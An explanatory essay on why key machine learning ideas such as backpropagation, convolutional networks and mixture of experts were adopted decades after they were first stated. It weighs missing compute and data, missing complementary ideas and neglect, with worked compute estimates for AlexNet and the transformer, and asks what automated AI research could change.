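# Why important machine learning ideas were recognised late, and what that implies for automated research

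## The two explanations and the delays they must explain

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Neural networks have been its dominant method since about 2012, and image recognition, machine translation and chatbots now all rely on them. Most of the ideas in these networks are much older than their success. Researchers stated several of them in workable form ten, twenty or even forty years before the field adopted them. An idea's recognition lag is the time between its first workable statement and its general adoption.

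People who have studied these delays disagree about their cause. The cause was once a question for historians, but it now matters for forecasting the effects of automated research, in which AI systems propose, run and judge experiments with little human help. How much sooner automated research would lead the field to recognise its next important idea depends on what delayed the earlier ones.

### Neural networks, training and compute

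A neural network is a large mathematical function built from many small ones of the same kind. Each small function, or neuron, takes in several numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple curve φ, the activation function:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of a network that takes the brightness of every pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. A network's architecture is the plan of its connections. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and a recurrent network processes a sequence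 one item at a time while keeping a memory of earlier items.

Training a network means finding good weights. It starts from random weights, runs the network on examples, measures the error as a single number L (the loss), and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers L. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes with w. The list of these rates for all the weights is the gradient, and the procedure is called gradient descent.

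Getting the gradient cheaply is the hard part. The obvious way is to alter one weight slightly, run the network again and see what happens to the loss, but with n weights this takes n + 1 runs for every step. Backpropagation gets all the rates in one backward sweep. Take the smallest possible case, two neurons in a chain, with h = φ(ux), y = vh and L = ½(y − t)², where t is the correct answer. The chain rule of calculus gives

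∂L/∂v = (y − t)·h

∂L/∂u = (y − t)·v·φ′(ux)·x

Both lines contain the output error y − t. A longer chain only adds more factors, so the computer can start at the output, pass the running product backwards and read off each weight's rate along the way. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimisation specialist Phil Wolfe, who estimated that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. Griewank's own bound is also a small constant, whatever the number of weights. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network with 60 million weights, working backwards meant doing a few times the computation of one run instead of 60 million times.

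The factor φ′ in the second formula is the slope of the activation function. The neurons of the 1950s and 1960s used a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so no error signal reaches u and the first neuron learns nothing. Backpropagation therefore needs an activation function with a usable slope. Such a function is a *complement* of backpropagation, meaning another advance without which an idea shows little or none of its value.

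Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training or an experiment uses. Researchers count it in operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, because this count, unlike running time, doesn't depend on the machine. In a network where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass and about twice that in the backward pass, or roughly six operations per example. Training a network of 60,000 weights on 60,000 examples, using each example twenty times, therefore takes about 6 × 60,000 × 60,000 × 20, or 4 × 10¹¹, operations. Convolutional networks need more operations per weight because they use each weight many times in one image.

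### Why the field was late

One explanation is that the ideas were good all along, but the field lacked the machines to run them or the will to try. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She points out that most of the algorithmic parts of deep neural networks were in place decades before the field accepted them. Ordinary processors execute instructions more or less one after another, while a neural network needs enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Deeper networks became practical to train only when researchers in the 2000s turned to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games. Geoffrey Hinton similarly told his students in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that computers had been thousands of times too slow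 and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Andrej Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, extends the point to software and is inclined to credit thousands of engineers for the leap of 2012 more than any new idea in the network itself.

The same explanation usually also cites fashion and inertia. Hooker notes that for most of the period up to the mid-1990s, the field expected AI students to master LISP, Prolog or both, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. According to Understanding AI, when Fei-Fei Li began assembling ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs later used to train AlexNet, a mentor advised her to grow with her field and not leap so far ahead of it.

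The rival explanation is that nobody could have known at the time which ideas would matter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that it is almost impossible to tell in advance which research programme will be fruitful. Copernicus's system of 1543 predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's and needed more epicycles. Its advantage became clear only after Kepler and Newton had added what it lacked. Patel concludes that AI developers cannot easily train a system to make conceptual breakthroughs by rewarding it for them, because people learn only decades later which ideas were breakthroughs. His cases come from physics, chemistry and biology. In machine learning, a researcher can often test an idea in an afternoon, so the argument needs further support before it applies there.

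*Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, by the pseudonymous essayist gwern, offers an explanation for neural networks. When compute and data are scarce, a researcher who builds prior knowledge into a program by hand will beat one who leaves everything to learning. The general method therefore looks worst when people are deciding whether to fund it. Gwern grants that existing supercomputers could have run impressive demonstrations years earlier, but only with the right techniques, which nobody could find without many failed runs on the same supercomputers. A reader who commented on the newsletter history concluded that conventional wisdom had been right, since the components of AlexNet did not work until somebody combined them.

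Gwern's argument is hard to file under either account because it begins from scarce compute and ends with an unknowable value. A worse problem for forecasting is that the account built on hardware and fashion combines causes that automation affects quite differently, since faster researchers can remove inertia but do not make chips. It is therefore more useful to ask whether each delayed idea lacked compute or data, lacked a complement, or was simply neglected.

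### What automation could do about each cause

An idea lacked compute or data if the experiment that would have shown its worth was beyond any budget of the time. Adding researchers or speeding them up does not raise that budget. Hooker estimated in 2020 that developing a new generation of chip takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million. Automated research can help indirectly, by finding ways to reach the same result with less arithmetic or by improving chip design, but its own experiments use the same stock of compute. Data is a more mixed case. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that student labellers would need more than 18 years to finish ImageNet, and Amazon's crowdsourcing service cut this to two years. The project had lacked labour, which AI systems can supply.

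Where the missing complement was itself an idea, automated research can search for it, possibly much faster than people would. If the complement was a faster chip, the delay counts as a case of missing compute. Searching for ideas is difficult because there are so many combinations to test. Fifty candidate ideas make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and an idea that needs two partners at once may show no benefit in any pair. Whoever judges those null results, human or machine, has to decide which failed ideas to test again in other combinations.

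Neglect explains the remaining delays, in which people had the resources to run the test and the complements existed, but they did not run it or ignored the result. Automation acts most directly on neglect. Yuxi Liu's essay *backstory of backpropagation*, which draws on interviews with the people involved, contains a nearly pure example. In 1982 the psychologist David Rumelhart told Hinton about a version of backpropagation he had worked out. Hinton replied first that it could not work, then that it would get stuck in poor solutions, and went back to the Boltzmann machine, a rival kind of network with a more elegant learning rule. Terrence Sejnowski, his collaborator on that machine, tried backpropagation in 1983 and quickly found it about ten times faster. After more than a year of trying to make Boltzmann machines train well, Hinton gave in and asked his ten students for a volunteer to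 program backpropagation. They all refused, arguing that real neurons do not send real-valued signals, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

An automated laboratory would run a test that takes one weekend without waiting for someone to volunteer. But in the same episode, Hinton at first misjudged the result. His first trial was a small puzzle in which a network had to pass eight inputs through three hidden neurons and reproduce them as eight outputs. The hidden weights lacked the structure he expected, so he concluded that backpropagation was not much good. He checked the error only afterwards and found that it was zero. An automated judge that had absorbed the field's expectations in 1984 might have rejected the method without checking the error. Automation is therefore more certain to remove neglect caused by a lack of labour or patience than neglect caused by shared beliefs about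 what a good result looks like.

### Four dates

To identify the cause of a delay, we need to know how long it lasted and when in the idea's history it occurred. In most cases, four dates are enough to establish both.

The first statement of an idea is the earliest account complete enough for a competent reader to implement it. The first working demonstration is the earliest implementation that performed a task, however small. The decisive experiment is the result that persuaded most of the field. General adoption is when the idea became a normal choice that needed no defence. The recognition lag is the time from the first statement to general adoption.

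The gaps between these stages are as informative as the total delay. A long wait before any demonstration suggests that nobody read the original statement, or that nobody had the resources to build even a toy version. If the idea worked on small problems and then waited many years for a decisive result, the most likely causes are missing compute, data or complements, though neglect can produce the same pattern. A long wait after the decisive experiment looks most like inertia. These are only first guesses, and each case needs other evidence before we can rely on them.

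### Backpropagation, 1970 to 2012

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey of the field, traces the mathematics of gradient descent through systems with many stages to engineering work in the early 1960s by Kelley, Bryson and other specialists in optimal control. In 1962, Dreyfus published a derivation that used only the chain rule. According to Schmidhuber, this early work lacked an explicit and efficient procedure for an arbitrary network of connections. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, gave one in his 1970 master's thesis.

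Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up over a long calculation, not how machines learn. Griewank explains that this problem has the same form as one that arises in neural networks, because both require finding how much a small change at an intermediate step alters the final result. Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish. He published some of its results in English only in 1976 and did not promote them as an efficient way to compute gradients, so there was little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

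Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, developed the method independently in about 1971, and he did have neural networks in mind. *backstory of backpropagation* describes the refusals he met. One of his examiners wanted theorems first. Marvin Minsky, the most prominent AI researcher he approached, declined to be associated with a model neuron that sent anything other than 0s and 1s, because biologists said that real neurons sent only those. When Werbos reduced the proposal to its simplest form, the committee agreed that it would work but said it was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. Eventually the political scientist Karl Deutsch offered him a respectable problem, a statistical model of nationalism and political assimilation that ten graduate students had failed to fit to data. The standard fitting method was too slow, so Werbos programmed backpropagation instead. It worked, and he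 received his degree in 1974.

That is the first working demonstration, although the model Werbos fitted was not a neural network. According to Schmidhuber's note *Who invented backpropagation?*, the 1974 thesis contains only a preliminary discussion of networks, and a 1981 paper by Werbos was the first to apply the method to them. A 1978 article mentioned the method, but the appendix explaining it was cut for space. Widrow and Lehr (1990) write in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* that Werbos's work remained "almost unknown in the scientific community". Widrow had more reason than most to regret this, because he had spent years in the 1960s trying to train networks with two adaptive layers and had given up.

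Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982, as did David Parker, and Yann LeCun published a version in 1985. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), published in *Nature*, was the version that lasted. It emphasised that the procedure created useful new features in the hidden layers, which earlier and simpler methods such as Rosenblatt's perceptron rule could not do. This answered the objection that the field had faced since the perceptron controversy of the 1960s. Widrow and Lehr credit the paper's clear presentation with finally making the method widely known. Within a year or so it was the most popular way of training networks with several layers.

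The year 1986 was decisive, then, only for people who worked on neural networks. LeCun's networks were reading bank cheques by the mid-1990s, but attempts on larger images went badly, and by 2008 computer science students were learning about neural networks as a backwater. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, acknowledges at the start of a later reprint that backpropagation in the 1980s had fallen short of what its advocates expected. General adoption came after 2012, when AlexNet reached 85 per cent accuracy in the ImageNet competition (counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five guesses), ten percentage points above the previous year's winner. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the approach, also dates the turning point to 2012 in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*.

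The recognition lag, as defined above, is the 42 years from Linnainmaa's thesis to AlexNet, with 16 years before the *Nature* paper and 26 after it. During the first 16 years, hardly anyone who needed backpropagation knew that it existed, and several who heard of it turned it down. Some of that was plain neglect, although Minsky, looking back, thought computers in 1970 had perhaps been too slow and expensive for it anyway. Ignorance cannot explain the next 26 years, because after 1986 everybody in machine learning could read about backpropagation and a great many had tried it. The 42 years therefore combine a period in which people did not know of the method with a longer one in which they knew it and found, on the evidence they had, that other methods worked better, so the total does not prove that the field was closed-minded.

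### Other ideas

The same exercise for other well-known ideas needs a few words on each, since every date is a choice.

Kunihiko Fukushima described the neocognitron, the ancestor of convolutional networks, in 1980. In 1989, LeCun used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives the same date. AlexNet was decisive, and most of computer vision adopted convolutional networks within about two years of it.

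Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a protected memory cell. Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published it in 1997 as a solution to vanishing gradients, in which the error signal shrinks as it passes back through many steps, and showed that it worked on artificial sequence tasks. Researchers embraced it after its results in speech recognition and then, in 2014, machine translation, and by 2015 Google's voice search was using it.

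The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is an activation function that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Fukushima used it in 1969, in a network whose weights he set by hand. Vinod Nair and Hinton showed in 2010 that it improved trained networks, and AlexNet's results convinced the rest of the field.

In a mixture of experts, a small gating network decides how much each of several sub-networks contributes to the answer. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton introduced it in 1991 and tested it on vowel recognition. The table lists Mixtral as the decisive experiment, though some would choose Google's Switch Transformer of 2021. Mixtral, an openly released language model from December 2023, matched a much larger conventional model.

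Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove random noise step by step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed and demonstrated them in 2015. In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel used them to produce images good enough to persuade other researchers, and by 2022 the best-known image generators were diffusion models.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as sums or code with tests, and training makes the steps that led to correct solutions more likely. Chen Liang and colleagues used this approach in 2016 to train a network to translate questions into database queries, rewarding it for correct answers. With o1, OpenAI showed in September 2024 how much the approach could improve large language models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method in January 2025 that others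 copied within months.

The transformer is in the list as a contrast, because it was recognised quickly. This architecture, which lets every item in a sequence draw directly on every other, appeared in June 2017 together with record results in translation. Most language researchers were convinced of its importance in late 2018, when Google released its language model BERT.

| Idea | First statement | First working demonstration | Decisive experiment | General adoption (approximate) | Recognition lag (years) |
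|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1974 | 1986 | 2012 | 42 |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1989 | 2012 | 2014 | 34 |
| LSTM | 1997 | 1997 | 2014 | 2015 | 18 |
| ReLU activation | 1969 | 2010 | 2012 | 2015 | 46 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 1991 | 2023 | 2025 | 34 |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2016 | 2016 | 2025 | 2025 | 9 |
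| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2 |

Apart from backpropagation, every idea in the table was generally adopted within about three years of its decisive experiment. The long delays came before that experiment. This seems to count against pure inertia, since researchers moved promptly once they had a result they believed. But the pattern is partly a product of hindsight, because historians identify the decisive experiment by looking back from adoption and tend to pick one close to it. The transformer is better evidence that researchers could change their minds, since they adopted the new architecture in two years. Any explanation of the long delays must also allow for that short one.

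### How dating goes wrong

Priority disputes push the first date backwards, because anyone who wants credit, for themselves or for a forgotten predecessor, has a reason to look for an earlier statement and can nearly always find one. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988, where others write 1970 and 1986. The 1976 paper is Linnainmaa's English article, and 1988 appears to be the year of a reprint. Griewank credits a Soviet group in chemical engineering with using the method about five years before Linnainmaa. Schmidhuber's survey cites Leibniz, in 1684, for the underlying calculus, but measuring the delay from then would give an absurd lag of 328 years. Hinton told Ford in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* that many people had invented versions before Rumelhart and that he himself gets too much of the credit.

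*backstory of backpropagation* distinguishes priority from paternity. Linnainmaa has priority but no paternity, since he was early but the later work on neural networks does not descend from his. For a study of recognition, this matters more than who deserves credit, because the neural network field did not examine his Finnish thesis on rounding errors and then fail to recognise the idea. If we count from when someone put the method in front of people who could have used it, we start with Werbos in the early 1970s, and the lag to 2012 is one or four years shorter.

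Another error is to assume that the idea people adopted is the same as the one first stated. Fukushima's neocognitron had the layout of a convolutional network but did not learn by backpropagation. The LSTM in general use has a forget gate, which clears the memory and which Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added about three years after the original. The 1991 version of mixtures of experts divided a problem among a few specialists. The version in today's language models saves compute by running only a few of its many experts on each piece of text, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues demonstrated it inside a large network in 2017. Counting from 2017 makes the lag 8 years instead of 34, which changes the whole interpretation of the case. The range of possible lags is even wider for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1986 *Nature* paper, published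 the basic learning rule in 1992, and Hung Le and colleagues applied the approach to a language model for writing code in 2022, using software tests as the check. The lag to 2025 is 33, 9 or 3 years, depending on how much of the final method the first statement must contain.

The remedy is to list what the adopted version added to the early one. If the additions are trivial, the idea still dates from the early version. If the idea does not work without them, they are complements, and the years spent waiting for them do not count as neglect.

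The table also includes only ideas that succeeded, a bias that more accurate dates would not fix. For each of these ideas, the field rightly ignored others that looked similar at the time. gwern argues that neural network research never lacked ideas, only ways to tell the good ones from the worthless ones before the compute arrived. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers in some decade set aside a thousand ideas and ten later proved important. A history of those ten would show the field wrong every time, even though a researcher at the time who picked one of the thousand at random would have had only a one per cent chance of finding a good one.

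The selection of examples also distorts estimates of the delay. Writers look for ideas that were recognised late because delay makes a good story, so they leave out quick successes such as the transformer and overestimate the typical delay. They also cannot include good ideas that the field is still ignoring, and this biases the estimate the other way because those delays may turn out to be the longest.

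## Working out whether computing power and data were missing

We can use arithmetic to settle much of any claim that an idea came too early for its computers. We divide the number of operations in the decisive experiment by the speed of a machine from the earlier year, then compare the resulting time and price with the time and money researchers had then. If the experiment would have taken a thousand years, researchers were not being closed-minded. If it would have taken a few weeks on machines that a university department already owned, the field did not lack compute, and we have to look for a missing complement or neglect.

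### Counting the operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, describes two ways to count. The preferred one works from the architecture:

training operations = 3 × (operations in one forward pass) × (training examples) × (passes through the data)

The factor of 3 adds in the backward pass. The other way works from the hardware:

training operations = (number of chips) × (peak speed) × (share of peak achieved) × (time)

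Large training runs usually achieve only 30–50 per cent of their chips' peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other. The second formula can also be solved for time to show how long an experiment would have taken on another machine.

AlexNet's forward pass takes about 724 million multiplications and as many additions, or 1.45 × 10⁹ operations per image. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained the network on 1.2 million images, going through them about 90 times. Training takes about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone, so the total is 3 × 1.45 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Six operations per weight, the rule for fully connected networks, would give only a twelfth of that. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak of about 1.6 × 10¹² operations a second.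 At full speed the two cards would have done 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, so the estimate implies that the run achieved about 30 per cent of peak, which is plausible.

For the transformer, Epoch AI counts 3.1 × 10⁸ operations to pass one token (a word or part of a word) forward through the larger of the two main models in the 2017 paper. That model trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so its single training run took 7.0 × 10¹⁸ operations, including the backward passes. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the operations for every model trained for the 2017 paper, including the variants the team built to find out which parts mattered, and got 4 × 10¹⁹, nearly six times as much.

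Epoch AI allows for such figures to be wrong by a factor of 3 either way when a paper reports the details, a factor of 10 when the estimator has to assume some of them, and a factor of about 31 when most of the estimate is guesswork. A conclusion about whether an earlier decade lacked computing power is useful only if an error of that size would not change it.

### Two experiments on older machines

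The roboticist Hans Moravec gives speeds for the older machines in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Supercomputers did a billion calculations a second in 1990 and a trillion in 1998. A cheap personal computer of 1990 did about a million instructions a second, or 1 MIPS, and the computers AI researchers used to run their own programs had reached 500 MIPS by 1998. The table counts one instruction as one operation and assumes that the older machines run at full speed and the graphics cards at 30 per cent of peak.

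| Machine | Operations per second | AlexNet | All experiments in the transformer paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer, 1990 | 10⁶ | 15,000 years | 1.3 million years |
| Supercomputer, 1990 | 10⁹ | 15 years | 1,300 years |
| AI researcher's computer, 1998 | 5 × 10⁸ | 30 years | 2,500 years |
| Largest supercomputers, 1998 | 10¹² | 5 days | 15 months |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 9.5 × 10¹¹ | 6 days | 16 months |
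| Eight GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 34 hours | 4 months |

These assumptions overstate what the old machines could do, perhaps by a lot. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical trying to fit a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He told the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, that he tried half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop workstation, because the processors spent their time passing data to one another.

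Computing power was clearly missing in 1990. Even if the estimate for AlexNet is three times too high, training it would have occupied a supercomputer for five years. In 1998 the largest machines could have trained it in about a week, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. In 2012 two gaming cards with a list price of $500 each did the same work in about the same time. So the necessary compute existed well before 2012, but not at a price that anyone would pay for an experiment with neural networks.

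A large grant could have covered a single run, since a week on a $20 million machine comes to about $130,000 if its cost is spread over three years. But a team does not get a network like AlexNet right on the first run. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs fifty runs, each as long as the successful one, to find settings that work. In 1998 that would have meant spending about $5 million for nine months on one of the best computers in the world, to test a method that most of the field had given up on. Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that no supercomputer's owner would have allowed this. In 2012 the fifty runs would have taken the same nine months on a computer that Gwern prices at about $1,500. Counting only the cost of the successful run therefore overstates what earlier researchers could have done.

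By contrast, a lack of computing power doesn't explain why the transformer appeared in 2017 and not in 2012. Eight of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet, in four computers costing perhaps $6,000 altogether, could have repeated every experiment in the 2017 paper in four months. Even if that estimate is too low by a factor of three, the work would have taken only a year. Memory would have been a complication, which a count of operations doesn't reveal. The larger transformer has 213 million weights, and the usual training method stores about four numbers for each, or 3.4 gigabytes in all. AlexNet's cards had 3 gigabytes each, so a team in 2012 would have had to split the model across cards, but AlexNet had already been split for the same reason. The five years to 2017 are not a recognition lag, since nobody had yet stated the idea, but they show what this kind of estimate looks like when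 something other than computing power was missing.

### The missing images

Data needs can be estimated in much the same way, by counting labelled examples instead of operations and hours of labour instead of chip time. Before ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li built Caltech 101, a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and checked the pictures herself over a few months. A network with 60 million weights can memorise 9,000 pictures. According to Understanding AI, ImageNet had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and Li's team paid three people to look at each image.

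AlexNet needed only the subset that Li made for the annual competition, which had 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, a tenth of the total. If the work is proportional to the number of images, student labellers would have needed about two years instead of the 18 that Li and Deng calculated for the full collection, and a determined laboratory could have managed that. Finding the pictures was probably harder than labelling them. Li took her candidates from Google's image search, and before such services existed, collecting a million varied photographs would have been hugely expensive. The earliest realistic date for the data is therefore in the early 2000s, several years before anybody assembled it. Some of that delay looks like neglect. Li recalls that before ImageNet people "did not believe in data", and many doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so much of it.

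For the first two years the doubters seemed to be right. Eleven teams entered the 2010 competition, and the winning entry used support vector machines, an older method for finding the best boundary between classes of examples. The entry was only slightly better than existing work. Fewer teams entered in 2011, another support vector machine won by a small margin, and Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too difficult for most algorithms.

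ImageNet came out in 2009 and the GTX 580 late in 2010, so for about two years before AlexNet, a graduate student could have bought the cards, downloaded the images and trained a similar network. Those two years are a rough limit on how long the field delayed once the data and hardware were available. AlexNet came twenty-six years after the *Nature* paper on backpropagation, and for nearly all of that time the images or an affordable processor did not exist. To blame neglect for more than the last two years, one has to argue that the field should have collected the images or bought supercomputer time sooner.

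### Changing only the hardware

AlexNet combined new data, new hardware and several new techniques, so we cannot tell from its success how much the hardware contributed. Dan Cireşan and colleagues came closer to a controlled test in 2010. They used standard backpropagation to train an ordinary fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits that researchers had used since the 1990s. The network was unusually large, with 12 million weights, and they supplied it with endless slightly distorted copies of the digits, as others had done before. Only the use of a graphics card was new. The network misread 0.35 per cent of the test digits, a record low.

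The card ran backpropagation about forty times faster than an ordinary processor, so training took just under five days instead of about six months. A patient group could have accepted the six-month run and set the record some years earlier. But hardly anyone starts a run that long without good reason to expect it to work, and nobody does twenty in a row. Here, too, the slower processor limited how many attempts a group could make more than whether it could make one at all.

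Hooker gives a larger example. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Few universities could afford the first version, but the change in hardware brought the experiment within their reach.

Cireşan's result is good evidence that limited compute had been holding back plain backpropagation, because so little else had changed. It did not persuade computer vision researchers to switch. Most of them regarded the problem as solved, and the previous record was an error rate of about 0.4 per cent, so the improvement was only about five fewer errors per ten thousand digits.

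### How much compute recent ideas used

Two famous cases may not be typical. Barnett's catalogue is the only systematic attempt to estimate the computing power used to develop a whole set of ideas. It covers 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and includes only those used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They range from the transformer to ways of dividing a model among thousands of chips. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the operations used to train every model in the original paper and added them up, sometimes using figures that the paper's authors supplied privately. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips.

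Excluding nine innovations that used negligible compute, the compute used for each new idea grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The amount of computing that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so developers' spending on each new idea roughly doubled every year. Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 innovations could have emerged if no project had been allowed more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. About half could also have emerged if each project had been limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips.

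This suggests that good ideas take little compute to test, though the nine negligible cases make the evidence weaker. Most of the nine are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so their results are identical by construction and nobody needs a full training run to validate them. Of the 36 entries in Barnett's table, 19 needed less compute than GPT-2, which took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. Without the nine, the count is 10 out of 27. One of the nine, a method for training across many GPUs, still needed a cluster as powerful as nearly 500 H100s.

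Publication date matters even more. Nine of the 15 innovations published before 2023 that used a measurable amount of compute fit under the GPT-2 cap, but only one of the 12 published since does. The reason is unclear. Ideas that need little compute may be running out, or companies with larger clusters may run larger experiments because they can. Barnett notes that researchers who were short of compute would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner, so projects may have used much more compute than they needed.

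The most serious gap in the catalogue biases the result in the other direction, because published papers describe the experiments that succeeded, and Barnett could not count the failures and false starts behind them. If each innovation took ten times the computing power its paper reports, only six of the 27 would fit under the cap. If it took a hundred times as much, only two would. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find the real ratio. Until somebody does, the finding that half fit under the cap applies only to the computing power used in the final, successful experiments. He also counted only the paper that introduced each idea, leaving out the work it built on and any later tests at larger scale, which often used much more computing power.

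Even a GPT-2-sized compute budget is large compared with what researchers had during earlier delays. It is enough to train AlexNet about 3,000 times, which would take AlexNet's two graphics cards about fifty years. Half of recent innovations fit within this budget, so compute was no obstacle to them at a well-funded laboratory in 2019, but we can't infer the same for a university group in 1995.

### The case for compute as the main cause

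Moravec made the longest-standing argument that computing power explains the delays. From 1960 to 1990, the general power of computers rose a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec calls the big freeze. In the late 1950s AI laboratories had the largest computers available. They used ageing PDP-10s in the 1970s, Vaxes costing $100,000 in the early 1980s, and workstations costing $10,000 by the middle of that decade. These machines all ran at roughly the same speed, so falling prices gave more researchers a computer but not a much faster one. After 1990 the power available to individual programs doubled every year, and programs that read text and recognised speech soon followed.

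His best evidence comes from tasks in which the winning method changed as computers sped up. When ordinary machines reached 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s, good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-designed letter detectors. Past 100 MIPS, programs began to learn unusual typefaces from examples, and eventually the best ones learned everything that way. We would expect this if learning was a sound idea that needed faster machines. Chess also fits, because it was the one prominent part of AI prestigious enough for computer companies to lend it their best machines, and chess programs improved steadily throughout the freeze.

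Hanson objected that the fields on Moravec's list, such as chess, vision and speech, were ones that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by processor speed. He added that those researchers chose problems that seemed limited by knowledge, where progress need not follow hardware. Moravec replied that his colleagues had misjudged those problems too. He argued that intuition needs enormous amounts of both computation and knowledge. He may be right, but he concedes that knowledge was also lacking.

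Hanson's other objection was that if compute per researcher sets the pace, the field should dismiss most of its researchers and spend their money on computers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model. It assumes that the price of computing halves every year and that 1,000 researchers with ordinary machines would reach human-level AI in year 20. Giving each remaining researcher k times as much computing then brings the date forward by log₂ k years, which is one year if half of the researchers are dismissed and three if seven-eighths are. With ten researchers left, each with a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware is ready by about year 14. Moravec did not believe that the ten would succeed, because progress depends partly on luck and ten people cannot try enough things. As Hanson pointed out, the model lacks a formula for how many successful trials a given mixture of researchers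 and machines will produce. Automated research changes the mixture in the opposite direction, adding researchers faster than machines, and the formula is missing for that case too.

AI researchers' own attitudes contributed to the freeze. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in many essays that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec told Hanson that this attitude, passed down to generations of students, was a lesser reason AI groups had no supercomputers, and that the main reason was that they could never have afforded one. A costing will correctly classify such years as short of compute, but in some of them the researchers had not asked for more.

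Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", writing that throughout the history of AI, general methods that can exploit more computation have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Albanie (2025) gives a first-hand example in *Reflections on 2025*. He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised architectures for computer vision when, early in 2021, a simple system that used far more compute in pretraining made them obsolete. However, Sutton's lesson is about which methods eventually win, and only indirectly about when they could have won. It is also based only on cases where general methods won.

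Gwern uses a story from Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, to show how far short early computers fell. Around 1981, when Norvig was a graduate student at Berkeley, Hinton came to talk about neural networks, and the students built one. It learned a simple logical function and then something slightly harder. They then gave it a real problem and let it run overnight and for another day, but it never settled on an answer, so they gave up and returned to systems based on hand-written knowledge. Assuming the machine did 50,000 operations a second, Gwern calculates that the whole attempt used as much computation as a 2020 GPU does in 0.8 milliseconds. Norvig guesses that a modern computer would have found the answer in five seconds, which, taken literally, is equivalent to about thirty years on the 1981 machine.

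Norvig was unsure of the date of the talk, though. Rumelhart told Hinton about backpropagation in 1982. If the talk was in 1981, the students were probably using some other learning rule, and more compute might not have helped them. The error fails to come down both when a run is too short and when the method is wrong, so an observer can't tell the two apart. This is the main reason to estimate the compute needed separately rather than rely on people's memories of what went wrong.

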